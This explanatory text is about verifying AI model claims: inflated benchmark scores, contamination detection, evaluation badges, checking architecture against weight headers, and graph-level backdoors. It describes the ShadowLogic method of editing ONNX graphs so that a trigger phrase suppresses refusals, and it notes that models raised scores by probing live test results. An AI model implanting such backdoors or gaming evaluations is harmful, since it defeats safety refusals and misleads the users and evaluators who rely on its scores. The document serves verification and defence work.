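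Reporting only the best of several runs can inflate a score even if no result is made up. Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the publisher tests each on 400 questions, which gives each score a standard deviation of two points. If the sampling errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 83% on average. The real inflation is usually smaller because all ten versions answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. A verifier who repeats the evaluation on those questions will get 83% again, so only new questions can reveal the inflation.

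When the publisher gives too few details to match the original setup, the verifier can try several reasonable setups and report the full range of scores. If some of them reach the claimed score, the verifier has little basis for an accusation. If none comes close, the publisher should be able to say which setup produces the claimed score.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, as the world's best open-source model. Outside testers could not reproduce its scores, and some accused Shumer of fraud. A month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an explanation and a new set of scores (VentureBeat, 2024).

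| Benchmark | Score at launch | Score in October | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9 | 90.94 | +1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91 | 89.02 | −2.0 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 99.2 | 95.22 | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13 | 87.63 | −2.5 |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in the evaluation code, which mishandled responses from an outside service and inflated some scores, including MATH and GSM8K. This explanation fits the table, where those two scores fell the most. HumanEval has 164 problems, so its two-point drop is about three problems. Chaudhary also said that tests had found no significant overlap between the training data and the benchmarks, and admitted that the team had released the model without checking that others could download and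 run it.

Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", according to The Decoder (2024). The evidence therefore shows that some of the launch scores were wrong, but not that anyone falsified them. The developers also produced the October scores, but they released the weights, training data and code so that others could check. Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two scores, but Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, pointed out that at least four had changed in the published figures.

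Some users made the more serious accusation that the online version of Reflection 70B passed questions to Anthropic's Claude, because the model seemed to call itself Claude in some answers. Chaudhary confirmed that some of this behaviour was reproducible but denied using Claude. When the October weights behaved similarly, a Reddit user suggested that Chaudhary could have spent the month training a new model to do so, but nobody produced evidence of this. If the developers had published a hash of the online version's weights in September, anyone could have checked whether the October files were the same.

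### Llama 4 Maverick

The dispute over Llama 4 Maverick was about which version of the model had received the advertised score. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the model on 5 April and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The announcement attributed that rating to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

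LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and added the downloadable version to its rankings. According to a social media post of 11 April, quoted in TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, that version ranked 32nd. In Meta's defence, heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental".

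*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the same rankings, counted 27 private Meta models on LMArena in March 2025 alone. The site let companies test several private versions without having to release them all, so Meta could pick the one that voters liked best.

According to a separate rumour, Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called this "simply not true". He blamed the uneven quality users had noticed on early problems with the software that various companies used to run the models.

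In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave the Financial Times a more damaging account. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". That would go beyond the LMArena entry, but it doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, because a company can submit a different model to each benchmark without training any on the test questions. LeCun may not have had first-hand knowledge. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

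Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores, but does not quote the admission. The public record clearly supports this for LMArena, but for the other benchmarks the main evidence is LeCun's account.

A verifier can catch this kind of substitution on an ordinary benchmark by running the downloaded weights. An LMArena rating is harder to check because it depends on thousands of human votes. In practice only LMArena could repeat the test, and it did so after people complained.

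### Numbers that do not measure correctness

Some impressive-looking numbers don't measure whether a model's answers are right. AliesTaha's *fable-traces*, a joke model from 2026, is an extreme case. A user complained on its page that it answered every question by saying that Egypt had beaten Australia. The model card for onnx-community's converted copy, also named *fable-traces*, describes a compact language model for short, conversational replies. The card ends with the disclaimer "This is a joke", which a commenter on the original's page said the author added later.

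A model that always gave the same answer would have perfect self-consistency, meaning that its answers agree every time someone repeats a question. Its output entropy, a measure of how much the answers vary, would be zero. If $q_i$ is the share of responses that give answer $i$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

With a single answer, $q_1=1$ and $H=0$. A model that answers "A" to every four-option question gets these perfect scores but is right only about a quarter of the time. A publisher could still truthfully report both numbers as signs of a reliable model.

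A model's speed also does not show that its answers are accurate. *fable-traces-NVFP4*, sakamakismile's quantized copy of the joke model, produced about 450 tokens per second across eight simultaneous requests. sakamakismile warns in the model card that readers should treat this only as a speed test, because the model failed basic reasoning checks and often went back to talking about Egypt and Australia.

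### Hugging Face's evaluation badges

Of the badges that Hugging Face shows next to scores, only "verified" depends on how the test was run. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, this badge appears if the score's file contains a valid token, which is cryptographic proof that the evaluation ran on the company's own service with Inspect, an open-source testing tool. Besides the "community" badge, there is a "source" badge for entries that link to evaluation logs or another outside source, and a "leaderboard" badge that links to the benchmark's page.

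The "verified" badge rules out a made-up number and makes the evaluation much easier to repeat. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), the post that launched the system, goes further and says the badge proves that the results can be reproduced. But a model that has memorised the benchmark can still earn a verified score of 100%, because the system, as the post admits, will not stop publishers from training on test questions.

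The badge also doesn't show how many times the publisher ran the evaluation, and the published file format has no field for this. A publisher could run the evaluation ten times and post the best result. The format has an optional field for the benchmark version but none for the model version. Unless the token records which weights the service tested, a publisher could replace the weights later and keep the badge. A careful verifier would compare the score's date with the repository's change history.

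The model's owner can also hide a score that someone else submits by closing the proposal to add it. For example, if a model's card claims 85% and an outsider measures 79%, the owner can hide the lower score. A verifier should therefore check closed proposals as well as displayed scores.

Other sites use "verified" for something much weaker. Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* explains that its mark means an organisation submitted the results through its own Hugging Face account. That confirms who reported the score, but nobody has to re-run the evaluation to earn the mark.

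## Detecting models trained on the test questions

Repeating an evaluation does not reveal contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions like those in a benchmark and has memorised the answers to half of the benchmark. It gets all of the memorised half right and 60% of the rest, so it scores about 80% every time anyone runs the benchmark, 20 percentage points above its score on new questions.

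Contamination is often accidental, because developers train on text collected from the web, where most benchmarks can be found. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that copies of a new benchmark quickly spread to code repositories, forums and other datasets. Even questions behind an access barrier can reach a model indirectly, for example through distillation (training on another model's outputs). The fact that a model has seen a test is therefore weak evidence that its publisher meant to cheat.

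### Writing a new test of the same difficulty

A fresh test is a fair comparison only if its questions are about as hard as the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tried to match the difficulty of GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, with a new test called GSM1k. They hired people to write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every review. The team kept 1,205, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

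The team checked whether GSM1k matched GSM8K in several ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more problems from GSM1k than from GSM8K. Two language models too old to have seen GSM8K did about equally well on both tests, but this is a weak check because models of that age could solve few problems from either test.

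Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new test at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. For a model scoring near 80%, the difference between two tests of this length has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points from chance alone, so a two-point drop could easily be luck, but an eight-point drop needs another explanation. Memorisation probably contributes, because models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop more.

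False alarms come mainly from imperfect matching between the new test and the public one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes another new test that passed four statistical checks of its similarity to a public one. Some of the 20 models tested still scored up to 16 points higher on the public version, and differences in difficulty may explain part of that gap. Comparing the suspect model's drop in score with other models' drops can show whether it was trained on the public questions only if some of the other models are known not to have been.

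MaxxBench, a recent successor, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a rerun of the comparison, in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models may have overfitted to the original tasks. But nobody matched the modified tasks for difficulty, and harder tasks would also be expected to lower both scores by similar amounts.

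A dishonest publisher has few ways to beat a well-matched fresh test. Rewording the test questions before training helps only if it makes the model better at new questions, which also makes the claimed score more accurate. Training on thousands of similar problems can help, because the fresh questions are similar to the originals too. A model trained on the test questions can also pass if it has learned to solve new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on fresh questions, and Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that the model could solve new problems anyway than that Mistral had kept the test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone.

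### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test that needs no new questions. A benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file should not systematically rate it as more probable than a shuffled order. A model trained on the file several times may have learned the order of the questions.

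The verifier joins the questions into one long text in the published order and computes the log-probability that the model assigns to it. The verifier then shuffles the questions $m$ times and does the same for each shuffled text. If $b$ of the shuffled texts get a higher log-probability than the published one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/100, even if the model has memorized the whole file. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles, each requiring the model to process the entire benchmark.

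To get round this limit, Oren and colleagues split the file into consecutive pieces, called shards, and shuffle the questions only within each shard. For shard $i$, the verifier calculates

$$s_i=\log P(\text{published order})-\text{average of }\log P(\text{shuffled order})$$

A t-test then checks whether the average of the $s_i$ is above zero. If the model consistently assigns higher probability to the published order across shards, the p-value can be tiny with only a few dozen shuffles per shard.

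The team measured the test's power by training a model with 1.4 billion weights on text that included ten known test sets. The sharded test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but none of the three that appeared once. In further experiments, detection became reliable at about four copies.

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If somebody sorted the questions by topic or put near-duplicates together, even a model that never trained on them may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU had a non-arbitrary order. As a control, they ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, and found no significant result on seven other benchmarks.

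Among four popular models, the lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a science benchmark called ARC-Easy. The team reported 38 p-values, and with that many tests a low one is more likely to occur by chance. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 38 to correct for this gives 0.0013. The result barely passes, and the team did not treat it as proof.

A publisher can defeat the order test by shuffling the questions before training. Fine-tuning software often shuffles by default, so a model fine-tuned on the test questions may pass even if nobody tried to hide it. The test also detects only the original wording, so it works best for finding benchmark files that ended up unchanged in a base model's training data.

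### Asking the model to finish a test question

A model that has memorised a question can often finish it from the opening words. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and checked whether the models reproduced the rest exactly. They repeated the test with LiveMathBench problems newer than the models.

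| Share of each problem shown | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 | 0.6% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |

The contrast in the middle column is strong evidence that Qwen was trained on MATH-500. The last column is less reliable, since Qwen exactly completed 5% of problems that could not have been in its training data.

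Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured these false alarms with seven models and 60 recent problems from AIME, a maths contest. When the models saw 40% or 60% of a problem, they never completed it exactly. At 80%, they did so 8.6% of the time, because many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and only that was left to write. A looser rule, which accepts completions that largely overlap with the original, gave false alarms 2.1% of the time at 60% and 13.1% at 80%.

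Anand recommends showing the model at most 60% of a problem, leaving at least 15 words for it to complete, and giving the same problem to models from other families. If they can finish it too, the ending is probably predictable. After this correction, the test still flagged 11.4% of MATH-500 problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the 60% setting, but no more than 1.6% for any model outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family.

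The completion test also seems to miss contamination. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed over half of MATH-500, but the fine-tune completed only 2.6%. The fine-tune may still benefit from its base model's exposure to the problems even though it recites them less often, but Anand's results do not prove this. The test may not work on chat models at all. *KMMMU* (2026), which introduces a Korean benchmark, reports that a completion test on three leading models produced mostly refusals or poor continuations.

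*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a more sensitive test that still needs only the model's text output. The model predicts selected words of a test item twice, once with other items from the same dataset placed before it and once without them. The extra items tend to help with unfamiliar text and to disrupt the recall of memorised text. On 11 older base models with known training data, the test detected 89% of the datasets the models had seen, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Its AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.73 for verbatim completion. However, the unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones, so differences in the text may explain some of the test's success. The method, like membership inference (covered in a later section), gives much weaker evidence about a single document than about a whole dataset.

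### Models that recite the test unprompted

A model might complete a test question correctly because the ending was predictable, but that explanation is much less plausible when it writes out whole questions that nobody showed it. On 5 November 2026 Baidu released ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base with results on 30 benchmarks, according to IT之家's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a test in which the model was given a few solved examples and one test question, then allowed to keep writing after its answer. It wrote the next questions in the benchmark, in order and with their answers. In one programming problem it also reproduced a typo, "examble".

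Across many such runs, the model wrote out 96.3% of the HumanEval programming problems with their official solutions. It did the same for 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80.1% of GSM8K. Under the same procedure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base produced 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

This method can raise false alarms too. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one can produce the other without having memorised it. The method flagged 13 to 14% of that benchmark as leaked for each of the four models tested. It can also miss leaks, because it requires an exact copy of both question and answer. ERNIE's figure for HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's problems with its own reference solutions, was only 6.1%.

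The team then recalculated each model's scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last of the four. The lower figure may understate its real ability, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. Reciting questions in file order suggests that whole benchmark files were in the training data. This can happen by accident when a company collects code and web pages on this scale, so the study doesn't show that Baidu cheated.

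If an AI agent states rules it was never told, that can be a sign that it was trained on the test. The same team gave two Kimi models tasks from Terminal-Bench, whose scoring tests are hidden from the agent. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while the older Kimi K3 did so on 1 of 63. In a separate probe, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a Bach-style chorale. Typical ranges are textbook knowledge, so this example is weak on its own. The comparison with Kimi K3 is better evidence, because the older model could have guessed such rules too.

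### Paraphrased questions and reasoning models

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that detectors based on exact wording become less reliable when test questions are paraphrased before training. Training on altered copies of test questions can still raise scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same subject, according to experiments described in another survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026).

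Later training can also make contamination harder to detect. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a model on half the questions from each of six benchmarks and tested whether ten detectors could tell the two halves apart. One standard detector, based on the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, had an average AUROC of 0.75, which fell to 0.61 after reinforcement learning on clean questions.

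The contaminated model's scores stayed inflated after reinforcement learning, averaging 45.6% compared with 40.5% for a clean model given the same training. When contamination was the last stage of training, in a model that could already reason well, most detectors did little better than chance.

Test questions can also enter training during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a detector for this case and reports an average AUC up to 30% better than that of earlier methods. This kind of contamination may matter less if missed, since Wang and colleagues found that it did not significantly change scores after short training.

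All of these detectors rely on traces of memorisation. A test with new questions directly measures how much the score is inflated, so it should still work after those traces have gone, although Wang and colleagues did not try one.

### Secret test sets

A benchmark's owner can try to prevent contamination by keeping the questions secret. Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, initially published only 50 of its questions. It promised to release the rest by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Testing a closed model still meant sending the questions to its developer's servers, so the company held back some extra questions in case the others leaked. On its leaderboards with secret questions, Scale AI features a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. A verifier who has downloaded the weights avoids exposing the questions to the developer by running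 the test on their own computer.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a public set of 500 programming tasks. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or the exact task description for some of them. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws, such as scoring tests that rejected correct solutions, in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). Any outsider could have done the same audit because the tasks were public, whereas users of a secret benchmark depend on its owner to find and admit such flaws.

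Scores can also leak the answers to secret questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and its host reports exact scores. A publisher submits 400 sets of random answers, reverses every set that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers will be about 69% correct, even though the publisher never read a question. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) describes a milder real case, in which language models received live scores on a test set and raised them by trying many slightly different solutions. Hosts can reduce this leakage by rounding scores and limiting submissions.

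Some benchmarks combine public and secret questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) released 2,500 questions and kept a private set to check for overfitting. Benchmarks can also replace their questions regularly. ArxivRollBench, described in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025), builds each edition from six months of recent scientific papers. A model trained before those papers appeared cannot have seen them, but scores from different editions are comparable only if the questions stay equally hard.

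## Checking the stated architecture against the weights and the computation graph

A benchmark score reveals little about a model's design, so most users rely on the configuration file for that information. A verifier can check this file against the weights file, because the shapes of the tensors depend on the network's design. The verifier can read those shapes without running the model or even downloading the weights.

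### Reading the header of a weights file

Many publishers store weights in the Safetensors format. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the format's specification, divides each file into three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header in bytes. The header comes next and lists every tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The weights fill the rest.

Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains how to fetch only the header. The verifier requests the first eight bytes, reads the header's length, N, from them, and requests the next N bytes. For a mid-sized language model, the header is typically tens of kilobytes in a download of more than ten gigabytes. Publishers often split large models across several files, and the verifier then has to read each file's header.

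The header of the weights file for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, lists a tensor of 768 numbers that starts at byte 223,154,176 and ends at byte 223,157,248. At four bytes per number, the tensor should occupy 3,072 bytes, which matches those positions. The loading software makes the same comparison, and its source code on docs.rs defines an error for a tensor whose shape doesn't fit its position in the file. A publisher therefore can't just write a larger shape into the header.

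However, the loader doesn't check the tensors' values. A publisher could make a model look bigger by adding tensors of random numbers that the network never uses. The verifier would notice these tensors because their names match nothing in the stated architecture.

In models that follow the design of Meta's Llama, the main dimensions are easy to find:

| Dimension | Where it appears in the header | Example |
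|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, V (how many different tokens the model knows) | Rows of `model.embed_tokens.weight` | 32,000 |
| Width, d (how many numbers represent each token inside the network) | Columns of the same tensor | 4,096 |
| Layers, L | Highest number after `model.layers.`, plus one | 32 |
| Feed-forward width, f (the size of the larger block in each layer) | Rows of `mlp.gate_proj.weight` | 11,008 |

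Some models have several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each layer, and a small router that chooses which experts process each token. The router's tensor normally has one row per expert, so its shape gives the number of experts.

A publisher can rename a model's tensors to present a known design as new. Sorting the tensors by shape and ignoring their names will often reveal the known design. Matching shapes show only that two models share an architecture, since models trained separately can have the same architecture.

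### Counting the parameters

The verifier can also add up the parameters, another name for the individual weights. A Llama-style model with the dimensions above should have

$$P=2Vd+L(4d^2+3df+2d)+d$$

parameters. The first term covers two tables, one that turns tokens into lists of numbers and one that turns the network's result back into tokens. Each layer has four attention matrices of size $d\times d$, three feed-forward matrices of size $d\times f$, and two normalisation vectors of length $d$. One more normalisation vector follows the last layer.

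| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tables | 2 × 32,000 × 4,096 | 262,144,000 |
| Attention | 32 × 4 × 4,096² | 2,147,483,648 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 32 × 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 | 4,328,521,728 |
| Normalisation | 32 × 2 × 4,096 + 4,096 | 266,240 |
| Total | | 6,738,415,616 |

Suppose the publisher copies the configuration file from a similar model and leaves its feed-forward width of 14,336 unchanged. The vocabulary, hidden width and number of layers still match the header. But the configuration specifies a `gate_proj` tensor with 14,336 rows, and the one in the file has 11,008. The formula gives 8,047,038,464 parameters, which is 1,308,622,848 too many. Dividing this surplus by $3Ld$ gives 3,328, exactly the error in the feed-forward width $f$, so the verifier can tell which field is wrong.

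That mistake would normally stop the model from loading, but a wrong number of layers may not. If the configuration file gives 30 layers instead of 32, Hugging Face's transformers library builds 30 and ignores the weights of the last two. If the file gives 34, the library fills the two extra layers with random numbers. In both cases it prints a warning by default, which users can easily miss.

The verifier should compare individual tensor shapes as well as the total parameter count, because two errors can cancel out. For example, an incorrect feed-forward width of 11,000 and an incorrect vocabulary size of 32,384 would together still give the correct total of 6,738,415,616 parameters.

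A file can also fail the count when its stated architecture is correct. According to Hugging Face, GPT-2's file contains 137,022,720 numbers, although the model has only 124,439,808 parameters. The other 12,582,912 are twelve grids of 1,024 × 1,024 fixed values, one for each layer, which prevent the model from using later text. In models that use one table for both input and output, the first term of the formula becomes $Vd$. Quantized files often pack several weights into one stored number, so the verifier has to account for the packing before counting.

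### Settings that the shapes do not reveal

Several settings change how a model behaves without changing the shape of any tensor. In a Llama-style model, these include the number of attention heads, the parallel units that relate tokens to one another. With a width of 4,096, the query matrix is 4,096 × 4,096 whether the model has 32 heads of 128 numbers or 64 heads of 64. Some designs, however, store a separate normalisation vector as long as one head, so the number of heads can be calculated from its length.

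The activation function, a simple formula applied to each number inside the feed-forward block, also can't be determined from the weight shapes. Two common choices are SiLU, which turns an input of 1 into about 0.73, and GELU, which turns it into about 0.84. A model run with the wrong function may still write fairly normal text.

Position encoding tells the network how far apart two tokens are. Llama-style models do this by rotating pairs of numbers inside each head. For a token at position $m$ and a head of size $h$, the angle for pair $i$ is

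$$m\,\theta^{-2i/h}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant in the configuration file. With $\theta=10{,}000$ and a head of 128 numbers, pair 32 turns by one radian over 100 tokens. With $\theta=1{,}000{,}000$ it turns by only a tenth of a radian, so the network misjudges the distance.

The stated maximum text length is even easier to fake in a Llama-style model, where a publisher could advertise a limit of 128,000 tokens by editing one number in the configuration file. GPT-2's weights include a table with one row for each position, so the table's shape gives the limit, but a Llama-style model has no such table.

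In mixture-of-experts models, the tensor shapes don't show how many experts process each token. If each feed-forward block in the example above had eight copies, the model would have about 37.0 billion parameters. It would use about 11.1 billion of them per token with two active experts, but only 6.7 billion with one. Publishers often advertise the number of parameters used per token, which readers can't confirm from the header alone.

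To test these settings, the verifier has to run the model. A short trial may reveal a serious error through garbled text, but per-token loss is more sensitive. It measures how much probability the model gives to each token $x_t$ of an ordinary text:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

The verifier measures the model's loss on the same text with the stated value of $\theta$ and with plausible alternatives. A working model of this size might have a loss of around 2, while one that guessed evenly among 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4. If a different value of $\theta$ lowers the loss from 3.5 to 2, the stated value is almost certainly wrong.

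Small differences are harder to interpret. Publishers sometimes change $\theta$ so that a model can handle longer texts, which can make it slightly worse on short ones. The verifier should therefore use texts as long as the stated maximum and look at the loss near the end, where a false claim about length would show up. The number of active experts may also be hard to determine, because a model trained with two might do about as well with three.

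### Predicting the architecture from the structure

Checking models one at a time would be slow for a hub with millions of them. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, built DARA, a tool to find wrong architecture labels automatically. They also surveyed 108 Hugging Face users about model names. Of the 52 who explained how they would spot a wrong name, 36 said they would read the model card or other files in the repository, and 24 said they would inspect or run the model. One respondent called the configuration file "the ultimate source of truth", although that file can be wrong too.

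The team gives examples of honest errors. NVIDIA's configuration for Parakeet, a speech recognition model, named the wrong model class, and users spent a lot of effort working out why it would not load properly. Longformer, a model for long documents, was first labelled as BART, a different design. Other mismatches reflect naming preferences. Meta named a translation model NLLB because it had a new tokenizer, but its configuration file lists the older architecture it uses, M2M.

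DARA loads a model and passes a dummy input through it to trace the computation graph. In the simplest version, it then counts how often each type of layer feeds into each other type, and how often each combination of layer settings occurs. A classifier uses these counts to predict three labels: the model type (the broad family), the architecture (the family plus the task-specific final layers) and the task. If a prediction differs from the publisher's label, DARA flags the model.

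DARA was trained and tested on 4,108 models covering 81 model types, 184 architectures and 22 tasks. The best versions predicted the model type correctly 99.0% of the time (the paper's results tables give this figure, but its abstract gives 94%), the architecture 72.0% and the task 76.3%. The simplest version reached 98.8% for model type and took 0.19 milliseconds per prediction once it had the traced graph. A hub could therefore run it on every upload, though loading and tracing the model takes longer.

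Most of DARA's errors involve models with nearly identical structures. The speech models UniSpeech and wav2vec2 share the same implementation, so DARA can find almost no structural difference between them. Language models for question answering and text classification often differ only in their last layer.

These accuracies measure how often DARA agrees with publishers' labels, not how often it catches false ones. If every architecture label in the test had been correct, DARA would still have flagged 28% of them. That rate is far too high for accusing publishers of false labeling, but it may be acceptable for a polite warning at upload. For task labels, the hub could limit flags to models whose label is not among DARA's top three predictions, which included a correct label about 90% of the time.

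DARA's evidence partly depends on the label it is meant to check. Hugging Face's software chooses which network to build from the configuration file, so a false label that still lets the model load could produce a matching graph. The team also left out 2,212 models that it couldn't load, including some with their own program code. A publisher could add such code deliberately to avoid the check.

### Recovering missing configuration details

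More recent work fills in labels that publishers left blank. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) collected configuration files from 317,133 language models. Their tool, SemFin, used the repository's tags and which fields each file contains to predict the model type with 97.7% accuracy and the task with 91.3%. For model type, the configuration fields alone reached 96.9%, compared with 46.5% for the tags alone.

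SemFin ignores the values in those fields. Changing the feed-forward width from 11,008 to 14,336 would not change its predictions, so it can suggest a missing label but cannot find a wrong number. It also always gives an answer, even when it has little evidence. The data included 990 model types, but the team grouped all but the most common into a single "other" category, leaving 32 categories to choose from. The 97.7% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well SemFin identifies rare architectures, for which a verifier would most want help.

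A model with the wrong $\theta$ or activation function in its configuration file will still load and run. Ajibode and colleagues' argument that developers can't arbitrarily change this file without breaking the model therefore doesn't hold for every field. It holds for the fields that determine tensor shapes, but their list of "structural" fields also includes the number of attention heads and the number of active experts, neither of which has to match any tensor's shape in a Llama-style model.

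### Backdoors in the computation graph

A Safetensors file doesn't contain a computation graph. The verifier's software builds one from its own code for the stated architecture, or from code the publisher supplies. Some other formats store the graph with the model, including ONNX, which developers use to move models between programs.

Oliveira and Fiser note in *Silent Sabotage* that ONNX has no built-in way to check whether someone has altered a file. They searched the internet for private software stores that anyone could open without a password. The ones they analysed held 1,453 different AI models, almost half of them ONNX models. Of 8,817 open stores, 6,259 also seemed to let strangers replace the files, judging by how the servers responded to requests.

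An attacker who can edit the graph can add a backdoor without changing the trained weights. The extra operations check the input for a trigger and alter the model's internal calculations when they find it. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) did this to two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, using a trigger phrase that made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. The original models complied with none of the harmful test requests. With the trigger, the altered versions complied with 62% and 70%, respectively. Responses took only about 1.2% longer, and ordinary answers looked the same as before.

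A verifier who hashes only the weights will miss a backdoor that an attacker adds by editing the computation graph. This mistake is easy to make with large ONNX models, because the format's two-gigabyte limit forces publishers to keep the weights in a separate file, whose hash stays the same when the graph changes. A signature that covers every file in the repository would reveal the edit.

Retraining may not remove a backdoor built into a model's computation graph. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of an image classifier with such a backdoor and retrained it on clean images. The backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while a conventional backdoor, stored in the weights, worked less than 2% of the time after the same treatment. In a user study by the same group, only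 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added operations.

It is unclear how common graph backdoors are outside the laboratory. Childress and colleagues report that Guardian, a commercial scanner, examined 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 warnings across 51,700 models. Those warnings also cover problems other than graph backdoors. Guardian flagged some ONNX and TensorFlow models for suspicious operations, including a popular file called SoccerTwos, but nobody has publicly shown that a trigger activates any of them. An unusual but harmless design could set off the same warning.

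### Comparing the graph with a trusted copy

Schulz and colleagues propose three defences. Publishers would hash or sign the whole graph, including the order of operations. The research community would keep a public register of hashes for trusted releases. Companies that use the models would automatically compare each new copy with a stored one and send any differences to a person for review. Reviewing only the differences is much easier than searching thousands of operations.

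Two programs may save the same graph with different names or in a different order, which would change an ordinary file hash. To avoid this, the verifier can compute a hash for each operation $v$ from its type, its settings and the hashes of its inputs $u_1,\ldots,u_k$:

$$h(v)=H\big(\text{type},\ \text{settings},\ h(u_1),\ldots,h(u_k)\big)$$

The hash calculation starts from the model's inputs and weights and ends at its outputs. Renaming an operation does not change an output's hash, but adding one that can affect that output does, because the added operation must come before it.

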